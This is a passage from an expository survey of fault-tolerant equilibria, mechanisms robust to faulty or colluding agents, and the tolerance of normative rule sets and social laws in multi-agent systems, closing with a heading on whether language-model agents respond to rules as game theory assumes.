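The 3.1% limit assumes that agents fail independently. If the other agents all run the same software and always fail together, complying is a best response up to a failure rate of 25%, however many there are. Spare capacity also raises the limit. If the project needed only eight of the ten agents, an agent could comply safely as long as no more than two others failed, and the limit for independent failures would be just under 20%.

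### A best response to every pattern of faults

A designer may have no idea how likely failures are, particularly if some agents are hostile. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, therefore doesn't assign probabilities to failures. The designer and the non-faulty agents know only that at most k agents are faulty. They don't know which ones, exactly how many, or what those agents will do.

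A combination of actions a* is a k-fault-tolerant equilibrium if, for every agent i, every group M of at most k other agents, and every combination of actions a_M that the group might take,

u_i(a*_i, a_M, a*_rest) ≥ u_i(a_i, a_M, a*_rest) for every alternative action a_i.

Each agent's action must therefore be a best response to every pattern of up to k faults, provided that the other working agents take their prescribed actions. When k = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When k = n − 1, where n is the number of agents, every agent's action must be a dominant strategy.

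Compliance in the ten-agent project fails this test at k = 1, because an agent that knew one other agent had failed would do better to ignore the rules. If the project needs only eight agents, compliance passes at k = 2 but fails at k = 3.

Agents whose goals nobody else knows also count as faulty. For example, Eliaz writes that Arab voters in an Israeli election between Ehud Barak and Ariel Sharon preferred Barak but stayed home to punish him. Their choice looks like a mistake only if we assume they cared only about who won.

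### Outcomes that survive the faults

One faulty agent can make the outcome inefficient even if every working agent has a dominant strategy. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy. Suppose three agents value an item at 10, 8 and 5. If all bid honestly, the first agent wins and pays 8. If the third agent bids 12 by mistake, it wins and pays 10, and the item goes to the agent that values it least. Honest bidding is still the first agent's best response, since it could have won only by paying 12 for something worth 10 to it.

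Eliaz therefore adds a requirement about outcomes. A game implements a social choice rule despite k faults if two conditions hold in every state of the agents' preferences:

- The outcomes of the k-fault-tolerant equilibria are exactly the acceptable ones.
- The outcome is still acceptable if any k agents depart from such an equilibrium in any way.

This is a form of full implementation, since every fault-tolerant equilibrium must give an acceptable outcome. Eliaz's condition, k-monotonicity, is stricter than Maskin monotonicity, under which an acceptable outcome can become unacceptable as soon as it falls below another in one agent's ranking. If outcome c is acceptable in one state but not in another, there must be an alternative b and a group of at least k + 1 agents such that

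- everyone in the group ranks c at least as high as b in the first state, and
- at least one of them prefers b to c in the second.

The group has to be this large because the designer cannot let k agents overturn an outcome when all k might be faulty.

Suppose three agents are choosing among rule sets X, Y and Z, and the designer accepts any rule set that at least one agent ranks first. Agent 1 prefers X to Y, the other two prefer Y to X, and all three rank Z last, so X and Y are both acceptable. If agent 1 switches to preferring Y, X is no longer acceptable. The designer's acceptance rule is monotonic, because X has fallen below Y in agent 1's ranking. It is not 1-monotonic, because neither of the other agents ranked X at least as high as Y to begin with. A rule that always gives one particular agent its favourite outcome fails for a similar reason, since that agent might be the faulty one.

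Eliaz proves that a game can implement a rule despite k faults if the rule is k-monotonic and satisfies Maskin's no-veto-power condition, there are at least three agents, and

k < n/2 − 1.

With ten agents, the design can tolerate at most three faults, and it takes five agents to tolerate even one.

The proof adapts Maskin's construction, in which each agent reports the state, proposes an outcome and names a whole number. With ten agents and up to three faults, the rules are:

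1. If at least seven agents report the same state and propose the same acceptable outcome for it, that outcome happens.
2. If exactly six do so, their outcome still happens unless the other four all agree on an alternative that none of them would prefer, according to the preferences the six reported. In that case the alternative happens.
3. Otherwise, the agent that named the highest number gets its proposal.

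If the working agents all report the truth, three faulty agents can't change the outcome. A fourth agent could join them in backing an alternative, but only one it likes no better than that outcome.

Suppose all ten agents tell the same lie, and the outcome is unacceptable in the true state. By k-monotonicity, some group of four could use the second rule to claim an alternative that at least one of them truly prefers. If the other three were faulty and claimed it, that agent would want to join them, so the lie is not a best response to every pattern of faults.

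The unanimous lie is still a Nash equilibrium, however, because if one agent dissents, nine still agree and the dissent achieves nothing. Eliaz considers such equilibria unstable, because agents would need to know what the others expect of the faulty ones, which is hard to predict. This argument is weak against the unanimous lie, because an agent gains from dissenting only if the right three others make the right challenge by accident, and few agents would expect that.

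Overestimating the number of faults can also make a mechanism fail. Suppose the designer allows for three faulty agents but everyone knows there are at most two. Two faulty agents and one dissenter still leave seven in agreement, so the unanimous lie is now a fault-tolerant equilibrium. Eliaz acknowledges that a mechanism that works for k faults may not work for k − 1.

For specific tasks, the designer can use simpler rules. Eliaz considers a single prize that should go to the agent who values it most. Each agent most wants the prize for itself, and otherwise prefers that it go to the right agent. With the same numbers, the prize goes to any agent that at least seven agents name. If only six agree, the other four can redirect the prize, but only by all naming the same agent outside their group. A working agent therefore can't win the prize by joining three faulty ones.

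### Coalitions and bystanders

Fault tolerance in Eliaz's sense protects an agent's reason to comply but not its payoff. It also assumes that working agents act alone. In 2006 Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern proposed a stricter equilibrium that addresses both problems. In their notation, k is the size of a coalition and t is the number of faulty agents. They combine two properties:

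- **k-resilience:** no coalition of up to k agents can change its members' strategies so that all of them do better.
- **t-immunity:** if up to t agents deviate in any way, none of the others ends up worse off than if everyone had complied.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives a simple game with a Nash equilibrium that is not resilient. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get 0. Otherwise, everyone gets 0. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two agents gain by switching to 1 together.

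His bargaining example is resilient but not immune. If every agent stays at the table, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, since its members would get 1 instead of 2. But if even one agent leaves, for whatever reason, the payoff of everyone who stays drops from 2 to 0.

A (k,t)-robust equilibrium is t-immune, and no coalition of k agents can gain by deviating, whatever the t faulty agents do, even if they help the coalition. A Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1 and t = 0. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2008) also uses a strong version, in which no coalition can benefit even one of its members by deviating. The strong version is appropriate when an attacker has hijacked several agents, because the attacker doesn't care if some of them lose. It also suits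 cases where one owner runs many agents under different names.

A game need not have any such equilibrium, but a trusted mediator can create one in some games.

### Replacing a trusted mediator

The device that advised the two vehicles at the narrow bridge is a mediator. Another example comes from Byzantine agreement, a standard problem in computer science. A general wants to order an army either to attack or to retreat, but some of the soldiers, perhaps including the general, are traitors. The loyal soldiers must all do the same thing, and if the general is loyal, they must do what the general prefers. This is easy with a mediator, because the general can tell the mediator which action to take and the mediator can tell everyone else.

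In an open system, there may be nobody whom all the agents trust. They might still get the same result by sending messages to one another, but this is difficult if some of them lie. Suppose a general commands two soldiers and one of the three is a traitor. The general orders a loyal soldier to attack, but the other soldier reports an order to retreat. The loyal soldier can't tell which of them is the traitor.

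Abraham and his co-authors found that private messages can replace any mediator whenever

n > 3k + 3t.

The agents don't need to know one another's payoffs, and the exchange takes a bounded number of rounds. Below this threshold, they need more help. With k = 1 and t = 1, meaning that rational agents act alone and at most one agent is faulty, the results are as follows:

| Number of agents | What can replace a mediator |
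| --- | --- |
| 7 or more | Private messages |
| 6 | Private messages, if the payoffs are known and the agents have a sufficiently harsh punishment, but with no fixed limit on the number of rounds |
| 5 | Messages and either a broadcast channel or cryptography, but only approximately |
| 3 or 4 | Messages, cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys, but only approximately |

"Approximately" means that an agent may be able to gain by deviating, but the designer can make that gain as small as it likes. The punishment must leave every agent worse off than in equilibrium, even if two agents refuse to take part. The negative results show only that a weaker arrangement fails in at least one game, so a particular system might need less help than the table indicates.

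The proof that six agents can't always finish within a fixed number of rounds uses a secret split among them. Each agent wants to learn the secret but would rather the others did not. If everyone knows which round is the last, an agent that already has enough information can send useless messages in that round, when the others can no longer punish it. Randomness can prevent this by keeping the agents unsure when the exchange will end.

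Abraham and colleagues concede that their results only move trust elsewhere. The agents must rely on channels that nobody can intercept and, in the smallest groups, on whoever runs the key directory.

### Agents that crash and agents that profit from disagreement

Agreement is easier when faulty agents can only crash. A crashed agent stops sending messages, perhaps partway through a round, but never lies. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, describes a protocol for soldiers who each start with a preference and move in step:

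1. In the first round, everyone tells everyone else its own preference.
2. For another t rounds, everyone passes on everything it has heard.
3. Anyone who has heard of a preference for attack then attacks, and the others retreat.

One working soldier could hear of such a preference while another doesn't only if a different soldier crashed in each of the t + 1 rounds after telling only some of the others. At most t soldiers can crash, so the survivors always agree.

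This protocol assumes that the survivors want to agree. On a blockchain, an agent may profit from making others disagree about which payments took place, because it can then spend the same money twice. Attackers did this in 2020 to steal $70,000 in Bitcoin Gold and $5.6 million in Ethereum Classic.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2021), in *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults*, study a network where up to t agents may crash and up to k others would collude to cause a disagreement. Messages always arrive, but nobody knows the longest possible delay. They prove that no protocol is robust in general if

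k + 2t ≥ n,

unless it rewards members of a coalition for betraying it. Existing protocols for such networks can handle crashes by any minority of agents, which means five out of eleven. At that limit, adding a single agent that profits from disagreement satisfies the inequality. Planning for at most four crashes would leave room for up to two such agents.

A protocol that is robust to k rational and t arbitrarily faulty agents is also robust to k + t rational agents and t crashes. A designer who can rule out lying and sabotage by faulty agents can therefore tolerate t more self-interested agents.

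*TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) presents a protocol based on rewarding agents who betray their coalition. Agents first make a provisional decision. If a coalition produces two conflicting decisions, its members' signed messages prove what they did. A member can then delay the final decision, publish the proof and claim a reward, funded by deposits that the rest of the coalition forfeits. If the reward is larger than the member's share of the stolen money, betrayal pays more than loyalty.

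The protocol works when the number of agents, n, exceeds both 3k/2 + 3t and 2(k + t), where k is the number of rational agents who would profit from disagreement and t is the number who are arbitrarily faulty. Seven agents can therefore agree even if two are rational in this sense and one is faulty. (The paper's own example has one rational and two faulty agents, which its formula rules out.) Only four of the seven need to follow the protocol unconditionally, whereas without such rewards more than two-thirds of the agents must, which means at least five of seven.

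### Byzantine, altruistic and rational agents

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, built a working system for a mixed population. They sort the machines in a network into three types:

- **Byzantine** machines may do anything, because of a fault, malice or an unknown goal.
- **Altruistic** machines follow the protocol even when it doesn't pay.
- **Rational** machines depart from the protocol if and only if they benefit from doing so.

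Treating every departure from the rules as a fault would not work in a network whose members might all be selfish, because no protocol can tolerate that many faults. Assuming that every member is rational is also unsafe, because one broken machine could bring the system down.

Some agents are altruists. Halpern cites a study of Gnutella, a file-sharing network, in which nearly 70% of users shared nothing while the most active 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Aiyer and colleagues' protocols don't rely on altruists and assume that at most (n − 2)/3 machines are Byzantine and that all the others are rational.

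A protocol can be designed for one of two goals. The stronger goal is incentive compatibility, which means that following the protocol exactly is the best choice for every rational machine. The weaker goal is for the system to keep its guarantees whatever rational machines do to benefit themselves. This lets machines take harmless shortcuts, so the designer doesn't have to make every step a best response.

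The system they built lets members back up files on one another's computers. If a machine signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data, the two messages together prove its guilt. Silence is harder to punish, because an outsider can't tell whether one machine failed to send a message or another is falsely accusing it. The protocol handles such cases in three ways:

- A machine can refuse to deal with another that has not sent an expected message.
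- Where the protocol allows a choice between messages, it makes the less useful one no cheaper to send.
- A machine that responds late has to do extra work.

In tests, the prototype backed up 100 megabytes across ten machines in under four minutes, and the owner could recover the data even if three of them failed.

The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Rational machines don't collude, and they follow the protocol when deviating would serve them equally well. They also expect the largest possible number of Byzantine machines to do them the greatest possible harm. A trusted authority decides who may join, so nobody can easily create false identities. Aiyer and colleagues had in mind groups such as students in a dormitory, and explicitly excluded networks that anyone can enter.

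### Large games that tolerate faults by nature

The ten-agent project becomes more fragile as it grows, but many large games become less fragile. Gradwohl and Kalai (2021) illustrate this in *Large Games* with people deciding whether to go out during a pandemic. Staying at home is worth a fixed amount, say 0.6. Going out is worth 1 minus the fraction of other people who are out. In one equilibrium, each person goes out with probability 0.4, which makes both choices worth 0.6 on average.

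Suppose there are 1,001 people, and 50 of them go out whatever happens. For anyone else, the expected fraction of others who are out rises from 0.40 to 0.43, so going out is now worth 0.57. Someone who sticks to the original plan loses only 0.012 on average compared with staying at home.

More generally, let δ be the most that one agent's action can change another agent's payoff. Then t faulty agents can change the payoff from any choice by at most tδ. If an agent's strategy was a best response before the faults, the agent can gain at most 2tδ by switching afterwards. In the pandemic game, δ is 1/1,000 and shrinks as the population grows. In the joint project, δ is 4 however many agents there are, because any one of them can ruin the result for the others.

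Gradwohl and Reingold (2014), in *Fault tolerance in large games*, prove two results about equilibria in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by deviating:

- If δ is low enough, every Nash equilibrium tolerates a number of faults proportional to n.
- If the game is anonymous, meaning that payoffs depend on how many other agents take each action and not on which ones, at least one equilibrium tolerates a number of faults proportional to √n.

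If there are four times as many agents, they can therefore tolerate about four times as many faults in the first case and twice as many in the second. *Does Nash Envy Immunity* (2017) describes a related finding by the same researchers, that honest players' payoffs hardly change if the number of faults stays below a threshold.

The result for anonymous games is less encouraging for rule designers than it looks, because the equilibrium that tolerates faults may be a bad one. In the joint project, which is an anonymous game, an agent wants to comply only if all nine others do. The equilibrium in which everyone ignores the rules therefore tolerates eight faults, while universal compliance tolerates none. Ehud Kalai has proposed measuring an equilibrium's viability by the smallest number of defectors that would make another agent want to change strategy. By this measure compliance scores 1 and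 ignoring the rules scores 9, which is another reason to doubt that agents would settle on compliance just because it is an equilibrium.

### Whether worst-case guarantees ask too much

Requiring a strategy to be best against every possible fault can exclude rules that agents would follow. In the ten-agent project, if each agent fails 1% of the time, complying has an expected payoff of 4 × 0.99^9, or about 3.65, compared with 3 for ignoring the rules. An agent that maximises its expected payoff would comply, although universal compliance does not tolerate even one fault in Eliaz's sense.

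Wong, Clement and colleagues (2011), in *Regret Freedom Isn't Free*, show that the problem is much more general. They consider systems in which some agents must communicate to produce a benefit, messages cost something to send and receive, and a sender can't prove that it sent one. In such systems, no (k,t)-robust equilibrium with t ≥ 1 involves any communication at all. The proof is short:

1. In any useful equilibrium, some agent must send a message before it has received one.
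2. The recipient might be faulty and have crashed at the start.
3. In that case, the sender would have done better to save the cost of the message.
4. The equilibrium therefore fails to be a best response to that fault.

It makes no difference how much the agents value the result or how little utility they lose by sending a message. Knowing more about the faults doesn't help much either. If the agents know exactly who is faulty but not what the faulty agents will do, any such equilibrium must exclude the faulty agents from all communication. The original proof still applies if the agents know that the faulty ones will crash immediately but not which ones they are.

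Abraham and colleagues avoid this result because sending messages does not reduce an agent's utility in their model. The proof also does not apply if agents are allowed a small gain from deviating and the messages reduce utility by less than that gain in total. Saving a few messages may not justify the effort of reprogramming an agent.

*Fault-Tolerant Hotelling Games* (2018) studies competitors who choose positions along a line, where each customer goes to the nearest one. With four or more competitors, the ordinary game has an equilibrium. If competitors might crash, the game has none, even though the crashes are random rather than worst-case, because the competitors all tend to move towards the centre. Vasal and Berry (2020), in *Fault Tolerant Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, find that in many games, when the others play certain strategies, an agent may have no single response that is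 best under all possible faults, although fault-tolerant equilibria can still exist.

Wong and colleagues propose that agents should instead respond to the faults they expect, and accept that they may regret it. One version assumes that agents maximise their worst possible payoff. In their example, each agent decides every round whether to send each of the others a message, and benefits if enough others send it one. Each agent keeps sending to those that have always reciprocated, but stops altogether if more than t agents have ever failed to send to it. For ten agents, coalitions of one, two faulty agents and a discount factor of 0.9, their formula implies that this strategy is an equilibrium if the benefit per round is at least 31 times the cost of a message. The strategy would not be (k,t)-robust even if the benefit were a million times the cost.

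Pessimism can also discourage compliance. In the joint project, an agent that considers only the worst case assumes that somebody will fail, so it ignores the rules. In the other version that Wong and colleagues propose, agents assign probabilities to different faults, and the same agent would comply at a failure rate of 1%. But the designer then has to know roughly what the agents believe, which Eliaz's approach was meant to avoid.

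Wong and colleagues also point out that a designer can apply different standards to the agents' incentives and to the system's performance. The system can still have to work under every pattern of up to t faults, even if the agents comply only because they expect most of those patterns to be rare. Using separate standards is sensible for accidental faults, because a designer can measure how often they occur. It is riskier with saboteurs, because an agent that wants the joint project to fail can refuse to comply every time. Once the others learn that such an agent is present, the 1% failure rate no longer gives them a reason to comply.

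## Rule sets that still work when some agents ignore them

The designer's objective depends only on whether enough agents comply, whatever reasons the others have for ignoring the rules. In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, Ågotnes and colleagues study how much disobedience a rule set can withstand. They remove only the compliant agents' forbidden arrows from the graph model of rules, then check whether the objective holds in the remaining graph.

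### Sufficient and necessary groups

The first step is to find out which agents' compliance the objective depends on. Let φ be the objective, and let η↾C be the part of the rule set η that restricts the members of a group C.

- C is **sufficient** if φ holds whenever all its members comply, whether or not anyone else does. Formally, K†(η↾C′) satisfies φ for every group C′ that contains C.
- C is **necessary** if φ holds only when all its members comply. Formally, every group C′ for which K†(η↾C′) satisfies φ contains C.

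Ågotnes and colleagues illustrate this with a computer room at a conference, which has one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Four agents use it:

| Agent | What it needs at the same time |
| --- | --- |
| a | Printer and PC |
| b | Printer and scanner |
| c | Scanner and PC |
| d | Scanner |

The agents act in turn, and each can pick up one item per turn. All of them follow some basic rules, such as taking only what they need. They might ignore the rule that an agent must put all its items back if it starts its turn with everything it needs. The objective is that every agent, again and again, has everything it needs. We assume that an agent keeps the items it picks up until its set is complete.

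| Who ignores the rule | What can happen | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | a keeps the printer, so b never gets it. | Fails |
| b | b keeps the printer, so a never gets it. | Fails |
| c | c keeps one scanner, and b and d share the other. | Holds |
| d | d keeps one scanner, and b and c share the other. | Holds |
| c and d | They keep both scanners, so b never gets one. | Fails |

The groups {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} are therefore sufficient. The group {a, b} is necessary, because the objective fails if a or b ignores the rule. It is not sufficient, because c and d could keep both scanners.

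### How many agents can ignore the rules

A designer who can't predict which agents will disobey needs a guarantee that holds whichever ones do. The tolerance of a rule set is the largest number k such that the objective holds whenever at most k agents ignore the rules, whoever they are. (Ågotnes and colleagues call this "resilience", a word that Halpern uses for resistance to coalitions.) The tolerance in the computer room is 0 because the objective fails if either a or b ignores the rule, even though either c or d could ignore it harmlessly.

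If a leaves, the tolerance rises to 1. Nobody else competes with b for the printer, and the other three agents share two scanners. If one of them keeps a scanner for good, the other two can still share the second, but if two do so, the third gets no scanner.

If all four agents are present but each needs only a PC, the tolerance is 2. Two agents can keep a PC each, and the other two can share the third. With a fourth PC, the tolerance would be 4, because every agent could keep one and the rule would be unnecessary.

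Extra equipment can therefore make up for agents that ignore the rule. In the original room, a second printer would raise the tolerance from 0 to 1, since a and b would no longer depend on each other and the two scanners would still allow for one hoarder. Adding a third PC-sharing agent or wording the rule more strictly would not fix the printer shortage.

Ågotnes and colleagues also call a rule set k-robust if the objective holds exactly when at least k agents comply. The room without a is 2-robust, and so is the room in which everyone needs only a PC. The original room isn't k-robust for any k, because three compliant agents are enough only if they include a and b. Since k is the number of agents that must comply, a lower k means the rule set withstands more disobedience.

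Tolerance conflicts with the aim of forbidding as little as possible. If the designer cannot drop any restriction without losing the objective, every restricted agent's compliance is necessary, so the rule set's tolerance is 0. A tolerance of 1 or more requires spare restrictions. In the room without a, for example, the designer could exempt any one of the three agents and still secure the objective if the other two complied.

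Counting disobedient agents also treats a single lapse like permanent defiance. If a kept the printer for a few extra turns and then put it back, b would only have to wait, and the objective would still hold. So the objective holds despite any finite number of lapses, even though the room's tolerance is 0. With a ban on collisions, however, one lapse can cause a crash. Ågotnes and colleagues mention a logic by French and co-workers that counts forbidden steps instead of disobedient agents. That count would suit a designer who expects occasional errors.

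### When more compliance does harm

A group is not always sufficient if the objective is met when only its members comply, because the objective can fail when other agents comply too.

Suppose a building has two exits, agent 1 has the key to one and agent 2 has the key to the other. The rules forbid either agent to unlock its door at night, but the designer wants people inside to still have a possible way out. If only agent 1 complies, agent 2 might still open its door, so the objective holds. If both comply, nobody can get out. Agent 1 is therefore not a sufficient group, even though the objective holds when only agent 1 complies.

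An objective of the form "it stays possible that" is existential, so having one more agent comply may remove the last path that satisfies it. Ågotnes and colleagues give an example from the computer room, where the objective is that b might stay without its equipment for ever. This holds if only b complies, since a can keep the printer, but it fails if a, b and c all comply.

### How hard it is to check a group

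To check directly whether a group is sufficient, a program has to consider every larger group. If there are 30 agents outside the group, that means about a billion combinations. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if a program can quickly verify a proof that the answer is "no", which in this case is a single larger group whose compliance doesn't secure the objective. The hardness proof translates logical formulas into rule sets:

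1. Give each variable in the formula its own agent, and give that agent a path through a state labelled with the variable. The rules forbid the path.
2. An agent that ignores the rules can reach its labelled state, and one that complies can't. Each pattern of compliance therefore makes some variables true and the others false.
3. Use the formula as the objective, but replace each variable with "it is possible to reach the state with this label".
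4. The objective now holds under every pattern of compliance exactly when the formula is true under every assignment of true and false.

Checking whether a group of agents is sufficient is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula is always true, a standard co-NP-complete problem. Checking whether a group is necessary is also co-NP-complete, as is checking whether every group of k agents is sufficient.

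Universal objectives, which describe what must happen on every path, are much easier to check. Extra compliance can't make them fail, so a program only has to evaluate the objective once, on the graph in which the given group complies and nobody else does. An agent is necessary for a universal objective exactly when the objective fails if everyone except that agent complies, so finding all the necessary agents among a hundred takes a hundred evaluations. The objective in the computer room is universal, and four evaluations are enough to identify a and b as the necessary agents.

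This shortcut helps less with tolerance. A designer checking whether the rules still work whichever ten of a hundred agents ignore them would have to test about 17 trillion groups one by one.

Purely existential objectives are also easy, although Ågotnes and colleagues use one to explain why the general problem is hard. Ignoring rules only adds paths, so if such an objective holds when everyone complies, it still holds however many agents stop complying. The hard cases are objectives that mix universal and existential forms, such as "either the vault is impossible to reach or the alarm is possible to reach".

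### Rules for a reliable group

Sometimes the designer knows which agents will comply, perhaps because it built them, and wants a rule set for which those agents are a sufficient group. Ågotnes and colleagues state that deciding whether such a rule set exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP, because the rules must work for every group of complying agents that includes those agents.

The paper's own definition makes the problem easier than its stated complexity result implies. A suitable rule set must secure the objective even when only the reliable agents comply. If the designer deletes every restriction on the other agents, the system will always behave as it does in that case, whatever those agents do, so the shorter rule set also works. A program can therefore search only the rules for the reliable agents and check each candidate by evaluating the objective on one graph, which puts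 the problem in NP. The stated result could be correct only if NP were equal to the level above it in the polynomial hierarchy.

Ågotnes and colleagues consider writing rules only for the reliable agents, but set the idea aside because the results might be better if more agents complied. Rules for the other agents can be a useful backup in case a reliable agent fails. But as long as the designer relies only on the reliable agents, these extra rules can't make an otherwise unachievable objective achievable.

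### A language for saying who must comply

A single number describes many safety arguments only crudely. Ågotnes and colleagues give the example of a plant that will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. With three sensors, two valves and one shutdown system, the plant has a tolerance of 2. It stays safe after any two failures, but could overheat if all three sensors failed. Yet it can survive four failures out of six if they leave one sensor and one valve.

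To express such conditions, Ågotnes and colleagues extend CTL, the language in which they write goals and objectives, with two operators. P stands for a description of a group, such as "contains a and b" or "has at least three members":

- ⟨P⟩φ means that φ holds if some group fitting P complies and nobody else does.
- [P]φ means that φ holds whichever group fitting P complies.

A designer can write "C is sufficient" as [contains C]φ, and "at least k compliant agents are enough" as [at least k members]φ. The overheating argument becomes the description that the group contains a sensor and also contains a valve or the shutdown system. The language can describe any pattern of compliance that secures an objective, but in the worst case the description grows exponentially with the number of agents.

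The operators can also specify when agents must comply, for example c from the start and d only after ten steps. However, an agent that has started to comply can't stop, so the language can't describe agents that pass the duty from one to another.

The logic also assumes that everyone outside the complying group is free to do anything, and it doesn't describe what an agent can achieve by choosing well. *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems* (Knobbout and Dastani, 2012) adds a way to describe this. In its example, two trains face each other at opposite ends of a single-track tunnel. Each can wait or go, and they crash if both go. One rule forbids them from going at the same time, and another forbids train 2 from waiting while train 1 has yet to pass through.

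If train 2 obeys the rule against waiting, train 1 can make sure that both get through safely by letting train 2 go first. Train 2 can obey that rule and still crash, because train 1 might go too. An agent's builder could use this kind of analysis to decide whether the agent should enter a system, given how much obedience the builder expects from the other agents.

### Robustness among agents that obey

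Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that work out sequences of actions, use "robust" in a different sense. They assume that every agent obeys the social law and ask whether the agents can still get in one another's way. Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, define two versions:

- A law is **rationally robust** if each agent can choose any plan that would achieve its goal if it were alone, and all of them succeed in whatever order their actions happen.
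- A law is **adversarially robust** if each agent's plan succeeds even when all the others are trying only to stop it, using actions that the law allows.

Even the adversaries in the second version are law-abiding. A law can therefore be adversarially robust and still have a tolerance of 0.

Karpas and colleagues test a law by asking a planning program to find a way for it to fail. The program looks for a set of plans that each work alone, together with an order of actions in which they clash or leave an agent waiting for ever. If there is no such combination, the law is rationally robust. They used this method to develop a law for a crossroads where cars arrive from four directions and all want to drive straight on:

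| Law | Result |
| --- | --- |
| No law | Cars crash. |
| Wait until the space ahead is clear. | Cars can block one another for ever. |
| Also give way to cars from the right. | Four cars that arrive together all wait for ever. |
| Wait as before, but only cars from the north and south give way, and no car enters a blocked junction. | The program finds no failure. |

Each check took a fraction of a second. Karpas and colleagues also ran the method on 66 standard planning problems, and it gave an answer within five minutes on 63 of them. Nobody had designed social laws for these problems, so the test probably measures how quickly the method finds failures more than how quickly it rules them out.

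Later work also automates the design step. *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2020) searches through possible laws until one passes the check, using the failures it finds to guide the search.

### Random outcomes and rewards

These planning models assume that actions always have their intended effect and that an agent either achieves its goal or doesn't. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) allows actions to fail at random and measures success by accumulated reward. Each agent still plans as if it were alone, assuming that the others stick to some default behaviour, such as standing still. Let E be the reward an agent expects on that assumption. The system is α-robust if every agent actually gets at least α times its own E when all agents obey the law and carry out plans made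 this way.

In the paper's simplest example, two robots start at opposite corners of a square of four cells. Each gets a reward of 1 for reaching the other's starting corner, but both get 0 if they collide. Each has two shortest routes, and they collide if they both pass through the same empty corner. If the law allows only clockwise movement, the robots use different routes and both get 1, so α is 1.

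That guarantee fails as soon as one robot disobeys. If it goes anticlockwise while the other goes clockwise, they collide. The tolerance is 0, even though α is at its maximum.

To calculate α, Fernandez and colleagues proceed in two stages:

1. For each agent, find every action that would be optimal if the agent were alone. There may be several in each state.
2. For each agent i, find the combination of everyone's optimal actions that leaves i with the lowest expected reward, F_i. Then α is the smallest value of F_i/E_i.

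The second stage is necessary because agents that are indifferent between two routes might otherwise choose a combination that makes them collide. Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on grids two cells high and of varying length. Each step carried a penalty of 1 and a collision a penalty of 100, and a robot's move succeeded with probability 0.6, 0.8 or 1. A failed move took the robot to a different neighbouring cell.

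When moves always succeeded, α was 1 for robots travelling in separate lanes, in the same or opposite directions. It was low for robots swapping diagonally opposite corners, because each could change lanes at any point along the grid. A law that made them travel clockwise and change lanes only at the far end raised α to 1. When moves could fail, no scenario reached 1, since a robot that slips can end up in another's path even if both obey the law.

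In a second set of tests, a robot could avoid slipping by moving slowly, but the penalty was 2 for each slow step and 1 for each fast step. A law requiring slow movement raised α to 1 except where robots swapped corners without the clockwise law. But the law also lowers E, and an agent cares about its guaranteed reward, α × E. For example, a fast system with E = 100 and α = 0.8 guarantees 80, whereas a slow one with E = 50 and α = 1 guarantees only 50.

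The results depended on the layout. When fast moves could fail, the slow law reduced costs for robots in opposite lanes but made no difference for those in parallel lanes. For robots swapping corners clockwise, it helped on short grids but hurt on long ones. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that a law requiring robots to slow down only when another is nearby might do better.

They leave incentives for later work. An agent in their model follows the plan that would be best if it were alone, which may not be a best response to what the others do, so a high α doesn't make a law self-enforcing.

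### Whether incentives and outcomes withstand a fault

A faulty agent can take away the other agents' reason to comply, and it can also make the objective fail even if they keep complying. A rule set may withstand both kinds of damage, only one, or neither.

The computer room can illustrate all four cases. Suppose that keeping equipment instead of sharing it is worth something to each agent, but at most 1 a day, and that the operator notices every violation. The operator can fine each agent that breaks the rule 2 a day, or it can pay every agent a bonus of 2 a day on condition that all four comply. Both schemes make complying a best response when the others comply. The table shows what happens if one agent is faulty and keeps its equipment:

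| | All four need only a PC | The agents have their original needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Individual fine** | The others still do best by complying, and the objective holds. | The others still do best by complying, but the objective fails if the faulty agent keeps the printer. |
| **Bonus if all comply** | The objective would hold if the others complied, but they now do better by keeping their PCs. | The others do better by keeping their equipment, and the objective can fail even if they don't. |

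With the individual fine, complying is a fault-tolerant equilibrium in Eliaz's sense, because the fine outweighs the gain whatever the other agents do. In the original room, that doesn't help agent b if agent a malfunctions and keeps the printer. A larger fine wouldn't help either, because agent a isn't responding to fines, but a second printer would solve the problem.

The bonus has the opposite weakness. When everyone needs only a PC, a single faulty agent means that nobody gets the bonus, so the other three stop sharing too. Since there are only three PCs, one agent may never get one. The rule set has a tolerance of 2 in this case, which suggests that one faulty agent is harmless. However, tolerance describes what happens if a given number of agents ignore the rules, and doesn't account for one agent's disobedience giving others a reason to disobey. Adding PCs would be an expensive solution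 when the operator could simply pay each agent for its own compliance.

Even with both individual fines and spare PCs, agents that hoard make the others worse off, so the arrangement isn't immune in Halpern's terms. If each compliant agent takes a free PC as soon as its turn comes, it has one about 43% of the time when everyone complies, 40% when one agent hoards and 33% when two do. In all three cases, the compliant agents still meet the objective of getting a PC again and again. If the designer instead required them to have a PC at least 35% of the time, the arrangement would tolerate only one hoarder instead of two.

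## Whether language-model agents respond to rules as the theory assumes

A fine changes what an agent does only if the agent weighs it against the gain from breaking the rule. Many current agents are language models, which developers train to predict text and then to produce answers that score well. Nobody programs them to calculate best responses, so researchers have to test how close their behavior comes to a best response.

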